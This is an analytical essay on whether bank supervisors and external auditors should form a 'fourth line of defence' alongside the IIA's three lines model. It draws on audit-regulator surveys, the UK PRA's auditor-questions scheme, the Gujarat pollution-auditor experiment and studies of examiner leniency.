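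The board's advantage is its authority over the business, which external auditors lack and supervisors have only in part. If UBS's board had demanded a reply by its next meeting to the internal auditors' warning about CDO slices, it might have got one. A board can also appoint a missing chief risk officer, overrule a chief executive and change how the bank pays its traders, which Arndorfer and Minto's fourth line would leave mostly alone. It could have capped UBS's balance sheet without being accused of interfering in the bank's strategy, since strategy is its job.

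However, boards already have this authority, and counting them as a line of defence does not make them use it. UBS, for example, considered capping its balance sheet but decided against it.

Boards can also be a source of risk. Derek Atkins and Anthony Fitzsimmons of the consultancy Reputability argued that the three lines in practice have four layers, with non-executive directors overseeing the other three. They drew on two studies of more than 40 corporate crises and failures. In the larger study, they traced every failure to how people behave and how firms organise and lead them. In their view, the lines offer no protection when such risks come from the board, because risk staff find them too sensitive to raise. They proposed a board evaluation that their firm had developed, so they had a commercial interest in the diagnosis. But their objection applies to Lyons and Reynolds, who make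 the board the last line.

The board is the last of Reynolds's five internal lines, so someone outside it would have to deal with a bad board. For a bank, that is most obviously the supervisor. Reynolds comes close to saying so. In his experience, few regulatory examinations challenge boards on how well they carry out their duties, and he wants supervisors to look at boards and executives in more detail.

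The case for counting executives as a separate line is weaker. They run the business that takes the risks, and a profitable desk makes their results look better too. They should supervise the head of the desk, but that supervision is closer to the first line's work than to an independent check.

### Arguments without tests

Lyons, Reynolds, DeLoach and Leech argue from past failures and their own experience, while ACCA and ICAEW explain a scheme they consider useful. None of them compares firms that use different numbers of lines. Vousinas's model is also a proposal. Atkins and Fitzsimmons studied the most cases, but only of companies that had got into trouble. Many companies with equally timid risk staff and overconfident boards may have avoided disaster, and a study of failures would not include them.

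A fair test of these models would be difficult to design because nearly every large bank has executives, a board, an external auditor and a supervisor, however many lines it counts. A researcher who compared three-line banks with five-line banks might only be comparing labels. A more useful study would measure something a new line is supposed to change, such as how many months a serious audit finding stays open before the board forces somebody to fix it.

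## The case for keeping auditors and supervisors outside the model

The IIA has revised its model twice since 2015 and kept three lines both times, but Arndorfer and Minto's paper does not seem to have drawn a detailed published reply. Most of the case against a fourth line comes instead from the rules that auditors and supervisors work under and from general arguments about incentives.

### Three versions of the IIA's model

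In 2013 the IIA was willing to count external auditors and regulators as additional lines if someone coordinated the work effectively, even though they have a narrower view of a firm's risks. It also said that regulators sometimes set requirements to strengthen a firm's controls, and at other times assess one or more of the three lines against those requirements.

When the IIA began to revise the model in 2019, it still listed attention to external audit and regulators among the old version's benefits, according to Accounting Today's *IIA proposes update to Three Lines of Defense audit model* (2019). But the new version gave them less attention. The IIA's *Three Lines Model* (2020) dropped the word "defence" and replaced the passage on auditors and regulators with a short entry for "external assurance providers", who give additional assurance to meet legal and regulatory expectations or at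 the request of the board or management.

An external auditor fits that description well, but a supervisor does not, because it is usually the body whose expectations the assurance has to meet. The IIA's current glossary, updated in 2024, lists regulatory agencies and external auditors among a firm's possible stakeholders, and the IIA holds the board accountable to stakeholders. In this version, a bank answers to its supervisor and does not count it among its controls.

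Some people had asked for a fourth line. Jayant Kumar Dash, a former executive director of the Reserve Bank of India, mentioned their suggestions in a 2025 speech to bank risk and compliance officers, which the Indian training centre CAFRAL published as *Compliance and Risk*. By his account, the IIA acknowledged the suggestions only with a bar at the side of its new diagram. The bar does not name external auditors and supervisors or make them a line.

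The IIA also stopped defining the lines as parts of an organisation's structure. They are now roles, and one person can hold both first-line and second-line roles. This change might have allowed the IIA to include outsiders as a line, since a supervisor can play a role in a bank's controls without working there, but the IIA did not do so. It also left the board's roles unnumbered to avoid confusion, though it conceded that they are logically a line.

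On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a Statement of Position, written mainly for boards. *The Three Lines in 2026*, a commentary from the risk software company Protecht, says the IIA acknowledges that the core structure is unchanged. The new material is largely about coordination. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the IIA now stresses coordination among management, risk functions, internal audit and external assurance providers, through shared planning, risk information and reporting. Neither his summary nor the IIA's own gives regulators a role in the model.

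The IIA also wants these providers to use one another's work where they can. Its professional standards require the head of internal audit to coordinate with external providers and consider relying on them, according to the IIA's newsletter *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026). Under an earlier draft of the 2026 statement, the board or its audit committee would have overseen decisions on reliance. The Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and lawyers, objected in its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026) that this might draw boards into individual decisions. It asked the IIA to make clear that boards would oversee only the overall framework.

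IIA Netherlands' *Statements of Position* (2026) also highlights the coordinating role of the head of internal audit. This differs a good deal from Arndorfer and Minto's triangle. The head of internal audit can plan with an external auditor and decide how much of the auditor's work to use. The head cannot coordinate a supervisor in the same way, because the supervisor assesses the internal audit unit and decides independently what to examine.

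The IIA's refusal to add a fourth line is not strong evidence that the idea is bad, because the IIA has an interest in the outcome. It represents internal auditors, whom its model presents as the board's most objective source of assurance inside the firm, and a fourth line would add another check after theirs. Protecht, which sells software to risk managers and so has its own interest, observes that the 2026 statements come from an internal audit perspective and that a less charitable reader could see them as an attempt to expand internal audit's role.

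### An auditor who mainly checks the accounts

An external auditor can approve the accounts of a bank that has broken its trading limits, and it can miss many other risks in the same way. A bank's accounts can be accurate even if the bank checks poorly for money laundering by its customers or runs a payment system that is likely to break down.

External auditors also cannot easily use internal audit to widen their view. The profession's rules allow them to rely on it only in very limited ways, as ICAEW notes in an article on the three lines.

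Supporters of a fourth line can reply that some countries ask for more than an audit of the accounts. According to the Basel Committee's guidelines, the auditor may also have to report on internal controls and on regulatory returns, the figures that a bank files with its supervisor. Arndorfer and Minto claim only that external auditors might assess the first three lines where this is relevant to financial reporting and regulatory compliance. The other lines don't cover everything either. The price verifiers who check the trading desk's valuations do not look for money laundering, but they are still considered part of the second line.

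This reply works for bond prices, capital figures and anything else that appears in the accounts. For many other risks, the supervisor would in practice be the only fourth line, so the proposal depends heavily on whether a supervisor belongs in the model.

### A supervisor who works for the public

A bank's interests can differ most from the public's when the bank is close to failure. For example, a bank might owe its depositors $100 billion but have only $98 billion of assets. If it closes today, the depositors (or their insurer) lose $2 billion and the owners get nothing. The bank could instead make a bet with an even chance of gaining $5 billion or losing $10 billion.

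| | Depositors' loss | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|
| The bank closes today | $2 billion | Nothing |
| The bet succeeds | Nothing | $3 billion |
| The bet fails | $12 billion | Nothing |
| Average result of the bet | $6 billion | $1.5 billion |

A bank's owners can gain on average from a bet that is bad overall. Risk managers and internal auditors can warn the board against it, but they work for the bank, and the IIA expects their activities to align with the organisation's objectives. The supervisor has to stop the bet even if the board, the shareholders and every control function support it. Calling the supervisor one of the bank's own lines of defence could obscure its duty to protect the public.

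Arndorfer and Minto are aware of the difference. They keep the supervisor outside the bank's boundaries and mention in a footnote that a regulator represents people who cannot protect themselves by private means. An organisation can also be part of a safety system without serving the organisation that benefits. For example, a hotel's fire plan includes the public fire brigade, but the brigade does not work for the hotel.

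Arndorfer and Minto's wording is less careful elsewhere. They give regulators an auditor's job when they describe them, along with external auditors, as providing additional assurance to shareholders and senior management, a description that closely follows the IIA's wording of 2013. In another passage they have external auditors setting the rules a firm must follow, which is a regulator's job. These slips suggest that the two roles blur easily once they share a line. The objection succeeds against these passages, but Arndorfer and Minto could meet it by writing the supervisor's public duty into the model.

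### Counting on the supervisor to catch mistakes

A bank might also take less care if it expects its supervisor to catch its mistakes. Suppose another price verifier would cost $200,000 a year and prevent an average of $300,000 a year in losses, so the bank should hire one. But if its managers believe the supervisor would prevent half of those losses anyway, the new verifier seems to save only $150,000 and no longer looks worth the money.

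The managers may well be too optimistic. If the supervisor prevents only a tenth of the losses, the bank saves $200,000 on the salary and loses $270,000 on the bonds. The supervisor's work also becomes harder. ICAEW expects firms that build more controls into the earlier lines to give outside assurers better information, and firms with fewer controls presumably give them worse information. For example, a bank with too few price verifiers has fewer reliable prices to show an examiner.

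Formally recognising supervisors as a fourth line could change what managers expect, even though supervisors already exist and a bank can count on them either way. A chief financial officer who wants to cut the price-verification team would find it easier to argue for the cut if the bank's own risk policy listed the supervisor as a further control on prices.

A better reply is that a supervisor can punish the bank. If an examiner finds the overpriced bond first, the bank may face a fine or a higher capital requirement. This gives the bank a reason to find the error itself, even if it is sure that the examiner would catch it. In the example, a bank that expected penalties averaging $150,000 a year for errors the supervisor caught would again have good reason to hire the verifier.

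Including supervisors in the fourth line is most dangerous if it makes them more lenient. Arndorfer and Minto want the supervisor to treat internal audit as an equal and win its trust, which could weaken the threat of a penalty. A supervisor might reasonably promise not to punish an internal auditor for sharing a half-finished finding, but it should not promise the same to the head of a trading desk who hid the problem the auditor found. Otherwise the bank would have less reason to pay for its own checks.

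### Judging controls that it helped to plan

The IIA's rule is that internal auditors should not give assurance on an activity they are responsible for, or recently were, because they would be assessing their own work. If the board wants an independent opinion on that activity, a qualified third party has to provide it.

A supervisor in the fourth line could easily get into the same position if it agreed with the auditors to leave bond prices out of this year's audit and the bank then lost money on its bonds. The supervisor would still have to decide whether internal audit did its job, since the Basel Committee requires supervisors to satisfy themselves that a bank's internal audit function is effective. A third party is harder to find, because few bodies have both the authority to review a supervisor's work and the expertise to judge it.

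Arndorfer and Minto can point out that supervisors already shape controls. The IIA noted in 2013 that regulators set requirements and then assess firms against them. Hardly anyone thinks this makes the assessment worthless. Arndorfer and Minto also suggest separate teams for collaboration and assessment.

But writing a general rule is different from helping one bank apply it. A supervisor that requires every bank to verify its prices independently can still say that one bank did it badly, but if it agreed to skip that bank's prices in this year's audit, it would also be criticising its own decision. Using separate teams reduces the problem, but both teams still belong to an authority that would rather not admit a mistake.

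More than any other objection, this one weakens the case for having the three parties set the audit scope together. The rest of the proposal could work without a joint scope. The supervisor could tell internal audit that it is worried about bond prices, then leave the auditors to decide what to test and to record their reasons in writing. The auditors would still get the useful information, and the supervisor would be freer to criticise their choice later.

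### The cost of more checks

One objection is that several layers of control give false comfort, because people assume that at least one must be working. The consultancy Reputability (2013) argued that the three lines failed to prevent the financial crisis, and its description of the model already included external auditors, in the same layer as internal auditors. This is a fair warning against trusting a diagram, but it doesn't show whether a better exchange of information would have helped.

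Additional checks also create work for everyone else. In his CAFRAL speech, Dash described a spiral in which a bank expands its risk and compliance staff to satisfy regulators, and the business units then have to hire at least as many people to meet the new demands. He also warned of "assurance fatigue", where the second and third lines duplicate each other's checks and the quality of the work declines. In a survey he cited, 40% of organisations struggled with duplicated assurance and only 16% had aligned their risk management across the three lines. A trading desk might have to explain the same bond price to a verifier, an internal auditor, an external auditor and an examiner, leaving less time to get the price right.

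Firms have been slow to coordinate assurance even among their own staff. The IIA's newsletter reports a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company. Only 9% said their organisation had a mature system for integrating assurance, while 60% of organisations had not started or were at an early stage. If most firms cannot yet coordinate their own departments, they will probably find it harder to coordinate with a public authority that has its own timetable and secrecy rules.

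These figures can support either side. Arndorfer and Minto would not create any new inspectors, and duplicated work is a reason for the parties to talk more, since the exchange they propose could let each one skip a test that another has done properly. The surveys covered organisations in general, and a bank under close supervision may do better than a typical company. Still, the figures suggest that the savings will not come automatically, because the meetings and reports would start at once while the parties would take time to trust one another's work.

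Dash also seems to have been right that financial institutions had often taken "defence" to mean defending one's own line rather than the organisation. More lines would give people more places to shift the blame. After a loss, the price verifiers could say that the external auditor had accepted their method, and the auditor could say that the supervisor had not raised any concerns.

### What the number on the line cannot settle

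Some of this dispute is only about labels. At Unilever, audit teams in individual countries are the third line and a corporate audit team is the fourth, according to ICAEW. Unilever's fourth line is therefore entirely internal. A bank could likewise call its supervisor the fourth line without changing how the two work together.

The Society for Corporate Governance warned the IIA that people sometimes turn conceptual frameworks into benchmarks for judging a firm's governance. A small bank with good controls could then spend money to show that it has a fourth line just because an examiner expects one.

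The main disagreement is about what external auditors and supervisors may see, what duties they have to the firm and who answers for a failure. A supervisor already has a right to the bank's records, so the open questions about access are narrower than they first appear. They include whether internal auditors should volunteer findings they have not finished checking, and what the supervisor may tell them in return. The supervisor could say that other banks value a bond at about $92 million without naming them, but if only two other banks hold the bond, the auditors could probably guess which ones. Someone might reasonably favour sharing early findings with the supervisor but oppose letting it give the auditors information about competitors.

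The second issue is whether the supervisor has to warn the bank. Suppose the supervisor learns in April that the bond is overpriced and keeps quiet because it is investigating another dealer. It has broken no promise to the bank if it is purely an outside check, but if it is part of the bank's control system, the bank could complain that one of its own controls withheld a warning. Arndorfer and Minto want the supervisor to share information in return for what it receives, which comes close to a duty to warn. A workable agreement would need to allow the bank to use any warning it gets but forbid it from assuming that silence means its prices are right.

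The IIA holds the board ultimately accountable for governance and managers responsible for the risks they take, even where the law gives risk officers a direct line to the board. Supporters of a fourth line could adopt this rule without giving up any of the meetings or exchanges they want. The bank would then have to staff its price-verification team as though no examiner were coming. If the $8 million error got past the desk, the verifiers and the internal auditors, the bank's controls would have failed, even if an examiner caught it the following week. If the examiner missed it too, the supervisor would have to explain its own failure to the public, but that would not excuse the bank's failure.

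## Whether closer ties bring better information without loss of independence

Arndorfer and Minto, who support a fourth line, expect a supervisor who talks regularly with a bank's auditors to learn about faults sooner. Critics of the proposal fear that the supervisor will grow too close to the bank to act on them. Both could be right, because an examiner might hear about an overpriced bond early and still let it pass to avoid embarrassing the auditor who told her.

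### How much supervisors use auditors' work

As early as 1989, the International Auditing Practices Committee's *The Relationship Between Bank Supervisors and External Auditors* argued that banking had become so complex that the two groups needed to understand each other better and, where appropriate, communicate more.

Arndorfer and Minto cited a survey to show how far practice still fell short in 2015. In it, 70% of supervisors had access to audit information, but only 50% reviewed it in their regular inspections. Arndorfer and Minto attribute the survey to the Bank of England in their text, but in their footnote they name Pascal Frerejacque and Johanna Lincoln, of a World Bank team, and a conference in Vienna on 28 September 2015.

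The footnote is almost certainly right. The World Bank (2015) announced that it had presented a survey of 35 countries at that conference, and *Banking Supervisors and External Auditors* (World Bank, 2015) reports the matching figures, with 29% of supervisors having no access to audit information and 50% not reviewing it in regular inspections. The Bank of England seems to have played a small part, as one of its specialists commented on the work and the UK was among the countries that responded.

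The 50% figure may overstate routine use. Half of 35 is not a whole number, so the figure must describe a smaller group. If that group was the supervisors who had access to the information, only a little over a third of all the authorities routinely used it.

The survey dates from the second half of 2014 and covers only Europe and its neighbours. Twenty-six of the authorities were from the European Union or Norway, and the other nine were from the western Balkans, the South Caucasus and Moldova. Only supervisors answered, so the survey does not include auditors' views of them.

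All the supervisors met external auditors, but usually only after the auditor had issued the report. The World Bank found that 54% never discussed the general findings before the auditor signed the opinion, and no country's law required such a discussion. A supervisor who hears in May that the auditor had doubts about the trading desk's bond prices can no longer ask for a few more tests before the bank publishes its accounts.

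The channel was much better for serious problems. The law required auditors to tell the supervisor about material fraud in 94% of the countries. It required them to report other significant findings, such as errors or weak controls, in 83%, and auditors did so by custom in another 14%. A fourth line would therefore add little for the worst problems, at least on paper, but it could add more for moderate ones. An $8 million overvaluation at a large bank would probably not trigger a duty to report, but a supervisor who heard of the same problem at five banks would want to know why.

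Few of these countries gave auditors a safe harbour. Arndorfer and Minto mention two ways round this: the auditor can pass the matter to the supervisor through the bank's management, or ask the board and management for permission to disclose it. Neither helps much if management is the problem. The United States had no such protection either, according to a 2015 review by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that Arndorfer and Minto summarise. The country relied partly on a rule requiring the bank itself to inform its supervisor within 15 days of receiving written notice of a violation from its auditors.

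Information flowed less freely from supervisors to auditors, because confidentiality rules often stopped supervisors from discussing a particular bank or the industry. Poor understanding of the auditor's role was another obstacle. The World Bank concluded that in many countries, perhaps most, supervisors did not fully understand the limits of an external auditor's responsibilities, and that this sometimes led to suspicion. The Dutch central bank said it was hard to explain the auditor's role to supervisors, most of whom had no accounting background. Even if the two meet often, a supervisor who wrongly believes that the auditor has tested every trading limit will be falsely reassured by a clean opinion.

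Arndorfer and Minto were right that supervisors were neglecting information they could have had, but much of this neglect was simple to fix. For example, a supervisor that already receives the auditor's letter to management, which lists weaknesses in the bank's controls, only needs to read it before the next inspection.

### Written answers to the British supervisor

A 2014 EU regulation required an "effective dialogue" between bank supervisors and external auditors. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, issued guidelines on this dialogue in 2016, according to the World Bank's *Supervisors and External Auditors* (2018). The guidelines cover what the two sides should discuss, in what form and how often.

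Britain went further. Part XXII of the Financial Services and Markets Act requires the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the bank supervisor within the Bank of England, to arrange meetings with the auditors of certain firms at least once a year and to publish the number of meetings. But a meeting can satisfy this rule even if nobody learns anything from it. In a PRA survey of external auditors, the vast majority of these contacts were rated only "reasonable", Arndorfer and Minto report. In some cases both sides wanted franker, broader and more frequent exchanges.

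Since November 2016 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has also put written questions to the auditors of British banks and building societies with balance sheets above £50 billion. Nine institutions were in this group when the PRA reviewed the scheme in 2023. The auditors see the questions before their main work begins, because the PRA wanted them to know its concerns early, and they answer in a private report at the end of the audit. These reports add to the auditor's existing duty to notify the supervisor of certain matters (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2016).

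Most of the questions concern losses on loans. The accounting standard IFRS 9 requires a bank to set money aside for losses it expects, before borrowers stop paying. The amount depends on the bank's forecasts of unemployment and other economic conditions, so an optimistic bank can report higher profits than a cautious one with the same loans. Suppose two banks each hold £100 billion of similar mortgages, and one sets aside £300 million while the other sets aside £900 million. Each auditor might find its own client's figure defensible. The PRA puts the same question to both auditors, so it can see how much the figures differ. Arndorfer and Minto say a bank's own controllers lack this kind of information.

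In its review, the PRA concluded that the scheme had improved the dialogue and helped it spot risks. Supervisors said the reports gave their meetings with auditors more structure, and auditors generally said they gained a better view of the PRA's concerns. The PRA also used the answers to check whether banks were ready for the end of the Libor interest rate, and to respond quickly to accounting problems during the Covid-19 pandemic. The scheme cost no more than the 5–15% of the audit fee that the PRA had predicted, though costs for simpler banks tended to be near the top of that range.

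The PRA also found that such a scheme can easily produce too much information. It had asked an average of nine questions a year since 2015, and some answers contained a lot of detail with no clear link to the PRA's concern. In 2023 it asked only three, and it planned to give future questions an explicit goal.

This review is the nearest thing to a test of part of the four-line proposal, but it is a weak test. The PRA was evaluating its own policy and relied heavily on surveys and interviews with participants. It found that banks got better at estimating loan losses, but did not compare them with similar banks outside the scheme. IFRS 9 was new, so banks would probably have improved with practice anyway.

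The British scheme also leaves out the most contentious parts of the proposal. It excludes internal auditors, and the three parties do not set the audit scope together. The PRA does not expect auditors to do any tests beyond the normal audit of the accounts. The scheme also does not rest on trust between equals, because the PRA gained the power to discipline auditors when it introduced the reports. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) welcomed the PRA's interest in the relationship but still urged care over the new reporting requirements.

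If the PRA's conclusions are right, a supervisor can get comparable information from auditors by asking a few fixed questions, while both keep their separate jobs. That would support Arndorfer and Minto's main argument but weaken the case for the closer arrangements they also wanted.

### Faults in the audits

Closer contact between external auditors and supervisors helps only if the auditors' information is reliable. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) collects the results of its members' inspections of the large audit networks. Its members are the national bodies that oversee auditors. IFIAR counts a "finding" when, for example, the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion.

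For IFIAR's *Report on 2014 Survey of Inspection Findings* (2015), 17 regulators reported on 148 audits of financial institutions big enough to endanger the financial system. They found deficiencies in 60 of the audits (41%). Auditors did worst on checking the value of investments and testing internal controls, each with deficiencies in 27% of the audits inspected. The figure for loan losses was 17%.

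IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) has lower figures in all three areas, but the share of audits with at least one finding is slightly higher than in 2014.

| Survey year | Audits inspected | Audits with a finding | Valuation | Control testing | Loan losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 148 | 41% | 27% | 27% | 17% |
| 2021 | 28 | 43% | 16% | 27% | 15% |
| 2022 | 39 | 33% | 0% | 7% | 30% |
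| 2023 | 46 | 46% | 9% | 16% | 19% |
| 2024 | 22 | 32% | 0% | 11% | 12% |
| 2025 | 39 | 46% | 17% | 6% | 12% |

These numbers don't establish a trend. The 17% for valuation in 2025 is 4 audits out of 24, so one more bad audit would have made it 21%. The rates also jump from year to year. For example, IFIAR's 2015 edition put the rate for loan losses at 51%, three times the rate of the year before. Inspectors often choose the riskiest audits and the hardest parts of them, so the average audit is probably better than the ones inspected.

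A finding means that the auditor gave an assurance without doing enough work to justify it, but the bank's accounts may still be correct. According to IFIAR, when regulators make a firm do the missing work, it usually finds no material error.

Across all the listed companies in the 2025 survey, the most common fault in auditing estimates was failing to test whether management's assumptions were reasonable, including failing to consider evidence that contradicted them. An auditor makes this mistake if she accepts the trader's $100 million valuation without asking what other dealers would pay. If she then tells the supervisor that the desk's prices are fine, the supervisor also ends up relying on the trader's untested valuation.

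A flawed audit still has some value. In a made-up example, 20 of 200 trading desks have a serious pricing error. A careful auditor finds 16 of the errors, while a careless one finds 4.

| | Errors found | Errors missed | Chance that a desk with a clean report has an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | 20 | 10% |
| A quarter of the audits are careless | 13 | 7 | About 4% |
| All the audits are careful | 16 | 4 | About 2% |

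The supervisor in this example should want the auditor's report even if a quarter of the audits are careless. But it should ask how the auditor tested the prices and keep checking some desks itself. If it cuts its own inspections because the auditors now talk to it, it could end up knowing less.

Arndorfer and Minto point out that auditors do not check capital ratios in the same way as the accounts, though a capital ratio may be the number that outsiders look at most. Requirements differ between countries, and some ratios may not be audited at all. Arndorfer and Minto suggest that external auditors could give assurance on these ratios, which would improve the information without requiring closer ties.

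### Why countries involve auditors

*Banking Supervision and External Auditors* (Masciandaro, Peia and Romelli, 2019) builds an index of how far each country involves external auditors in bank supervision. A country gets one point for each of nine features its rules may have, such as a requirement that auditors cooperate with the supervisor. The data come from World Bank surveys of 115 countries in 2007 and 2012.

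They begin with a model of why a supervisor would want an auditor. The supervisor can count how many of a bank's operations are safe and sound, but that number is the sum of two things it cannot see:

safe operations = the banker's effort + the quality of the business environment

A lazy banker in good times can look the same as a diligent one in bad times. If effort contributes 20 and the environment 40, the supervisor sees a total of 60, the same as if effort contributed 40 and the environment 20. An auditor who knows the industry can report which kind of environment the bank faced, and in the model this report is correct with probability *r*. If the two explanations were equally likely to begin with, a report with an *r* of 0.9 leaves the supervisor 90% sure of the answer, while one with an *r* of 0.5 adds no information.

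In the model, the supervisor may call in the auditor only when the number of safe operations is low, and it fines the banker if the auditor reports that conditions were good. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the auditor's accuracy and cost, and on the damage to the supervisor's reputation if the auditor sides with the bank.

Masciandaro and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may favour banks to win future work, but they do not model that choice. They include the risk in the auditor's cost and, for simplicity, assume that cost and accuracy are unrelated. In practice, an auditor who wants to keep a client may well become less accurate, which is the main worry about independence. The model helps explain when a supervisor would use an auditor, but not whether closer ties would compromise the auditor's independence.

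Countries scored 7.7 out of 9 on average in 2007 and higher in 2012. To explain the increase, Masciandaro and colleagues modelled the change in each country's score with an ordered logit, a method for outcomes that come in ranked steps. Scores were more likely to rise in countries that gave their central bank a bigger role in supervision, and in countries that oversaw auditors more strictly. A past banking crisis also made a rise more likely, but only where the central bank's role had grown as well. Countries that started with low scores were more likely to rise, partly because a country that already had nine points could not score higher.

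These findings concern the causes of auditor involvement. The study does not measure whether involved auditors helped supervisors find errors earlier or kept banks safer. It does give a reason for caution about comparing countries to measure these effects. If some countries involve auditors because they have had a crisis, auditor involvement will be associated with crises even where it only helps.

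Arndorfer and Minto write that the Basel Committee found a positive correlation between a closer auditor-supervisor relationship and both better audits and effective supervision. But the Committee's 2014 document is guidance for banks, auditors and supervisors, and it gives reasons to expect such a link without estimating one.

### How much separation independence needs

Practitioners disagree about how separate internal audit must be from risk and compliance. Borg, Baldacchino, Buttigieg and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the Adequacy of the Conventional ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Model*, interviewed people in and around Malta's banks about merging the three functions into one team. The bankers, the regulator and the external auditors thought the merger could not work because it would severely damage internal audit's independence. Experienced practitioners from outside banking thought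 the functions had too much in common to be kept apart, and they questioned the traditional idea of independence.

The interviews were about rearranging a bank's own staff, so they are only indirect evidence on a fourth line. Still, the regulator and external auditors in Malta objected to a merger on grounds of independence, and these are the parties Arndorfer and Minto would bring closer to internal audit. They might accept regular meetings, which are a much smaller step than forming a single team. People also tend to defend the arrangements they work under, and the outsiders who saw no problem would not be held responsible if there were one.

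Opinions like these can't show whether closeness makes a checker lenient. Cases where someone changed who paid for the checking or who did it can help answer that.

### When the bank pays its examiner

Switzerland relies unusually heavily on auditors to supervise banks. The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) has for many years left much of the on-site examination of banks to licensed audit firms. The bank pays the firm, and the firm reports to FINMA on whether the bank is following the rules. This gives a small authority the use of many expert staff, but it also makes the bank the client of the firm that examines it on the public's behalf.

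The IMF criticised this arrangement in 2014. According to Arndorfer and Minto's summary of its assessment, FINMA gave auditors too little guidance to make their examinations consistent across banks, and needed to do more in-depth examinations of its own. FINMA had added staff, but still had too few to supervise the whole banking system properly or to oversee the auditors' work, especially at small and medium-sized banks.

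The IMF also objected to banks paying their auditors directly. It proposed that the banks pay into a fund from which FINMA would pay the auditors. The banks would still bear the cost, but an auditor would not have to collect its fee from a bank it had upset. If the bank still chose the firm, however, a strict auditor could lose the next appointment, so the supervisor would also need a say in the choice.

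FINMA later revised its rules on these audits, effective 2019, so that auditors concentrate on the larger risks and visit low-risk banks less often. The change probably made better use of the auditors' time, but it did not address the IMF's complaint about payment, since the banks still chose and paid their auditors.

Other countries have a milder form of the same problem. About 60% of the supervisors in the World Bank survey had asked external auditors to do extra work in the previous five years, and the audited bank paid for it in about four cases out of five. Supervisors also differ in how much control they have over the choice of auditor. In Hong Kong, the supervisor could not reject an auditor whose competence or independence it doubted, according to another IMF review that Arndorfer and Minto cite.

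### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when the inspected firm pays its auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some plants but not others.

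Researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Other technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants hired and paid their auditors as before.

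Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely plants differ), and the worst polluters cut it most.

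The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of countries. If the new auditors had just been assigned cleaner plants, the repeat measurements would have shown it. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund, the random assignment or the threat of a second visit. A supervisor that adopted only the IMF's fund might see a much smaller improvement.

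The numbers from pollution audits are hard to apply to bank audits. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney, but valuing a bond that rarely trades takes judgment. Two honest experts might say $92 million and $95 million, so a supervisor could seldom prove that an auditor had lied. Bank auditors also have more to lose, because regulators inspect their work and shareholders can sue them, so it would be surprising to find large audit firms misreporting on the scale seen in Gujarat. A supervisor also could not assign auditors at random to the biggest banks, because only a handful of firms are able to audit them.

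In Gujarat, auditors became more truthful when they depended less on the plants they audited and answered more directly to a body that checked their work. The lesson that an auditor's honesty can depend on who hires it and who checks its work still applies to banks. It counts against relying on a bank-paid auditor as a line of defence, in either a three-line or a four-line model. It also supports one form of closer ties, because an external auditor who answers more directly to the supervisor may become more independent of the bank.

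Arndorfer and Minto partly address the auditor's independence by suggesting that supervisors make sure a bank's choice of external auditor is fair, documented and independent of management. But their proposal is mostly about meetings and information. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that supervisors who want honest reports should look first at the auditor's contract.

### Examiners who go easy on a bank

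The evidence from Gujarat does not show how closer ties affect the supervisor. Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer drifts towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees, and it need not involve money. An examiner who has worked with the same bankers for years may come to see a risky practice as normal because the bankers do.

It is hard to tell a captured examiner from one who has good reason to be satisfied. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) separates the two by comparing state and federal supervisors' ratings of the same bank. Many American banks answer to both supervisors, who take turns leading the examination. Because the timetable is fixed in advance and both supervisors apply the same rules and rating scale, any regular difference between their ratings of one bank is likely to come from the examiners rather than the bank.

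Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners, downgrading banks almost twice as often. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital. Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones.

One reason for the result seemed to be that state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy, which might suffer if a tough rating led a bank to lend less. Some also had fewer resources. The researchers found no support for the common suspicion that examiners are lenient with banks in the hope of a job there.

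This is good evidence that supervisors with the same rulebook can differ in how firmly they enforce it, and that the difference matters. But we can learn little from it about the effect of meetings, because state and federal examiners both visited the banks, and the study did not compare examiners who often talked to internal auditors with those who rarely did. Critics of the fourth line can argue that supervisors soften when they share the concerns of the people around them. Supporters can reply that, on this evidence, supervisors shared those concerns because of a local mandate and a small budget, which monthly meetings would not change.

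The rotation might be a useful safeguard. Arndorfer and Minto would have one team collaborate with internal audit and another assess it. If the two teams worked side by side for ten years, they could come to share the same views. An assessor from another office, or in some countries another authority, would be more likely to notice that the first team had become too comfortable with internal audit. Many countries already make banks change their external auditor after some years for the same reason.

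### A test of closer ties

None of these studies tests the arrangement that Arndorfer and Minto proposed. The PRA looked at information but did not measure independence. The experiments on pay and the study of examiners did look at independence, but none of them changed how often auditors and supervisors talked. Present evidence supports a fair case for written questions and early warnings between external auditors and supervisors. The case for treating internal audit as an equal is much weaker, because it rests mainly on psychological research into how people confide in one another.

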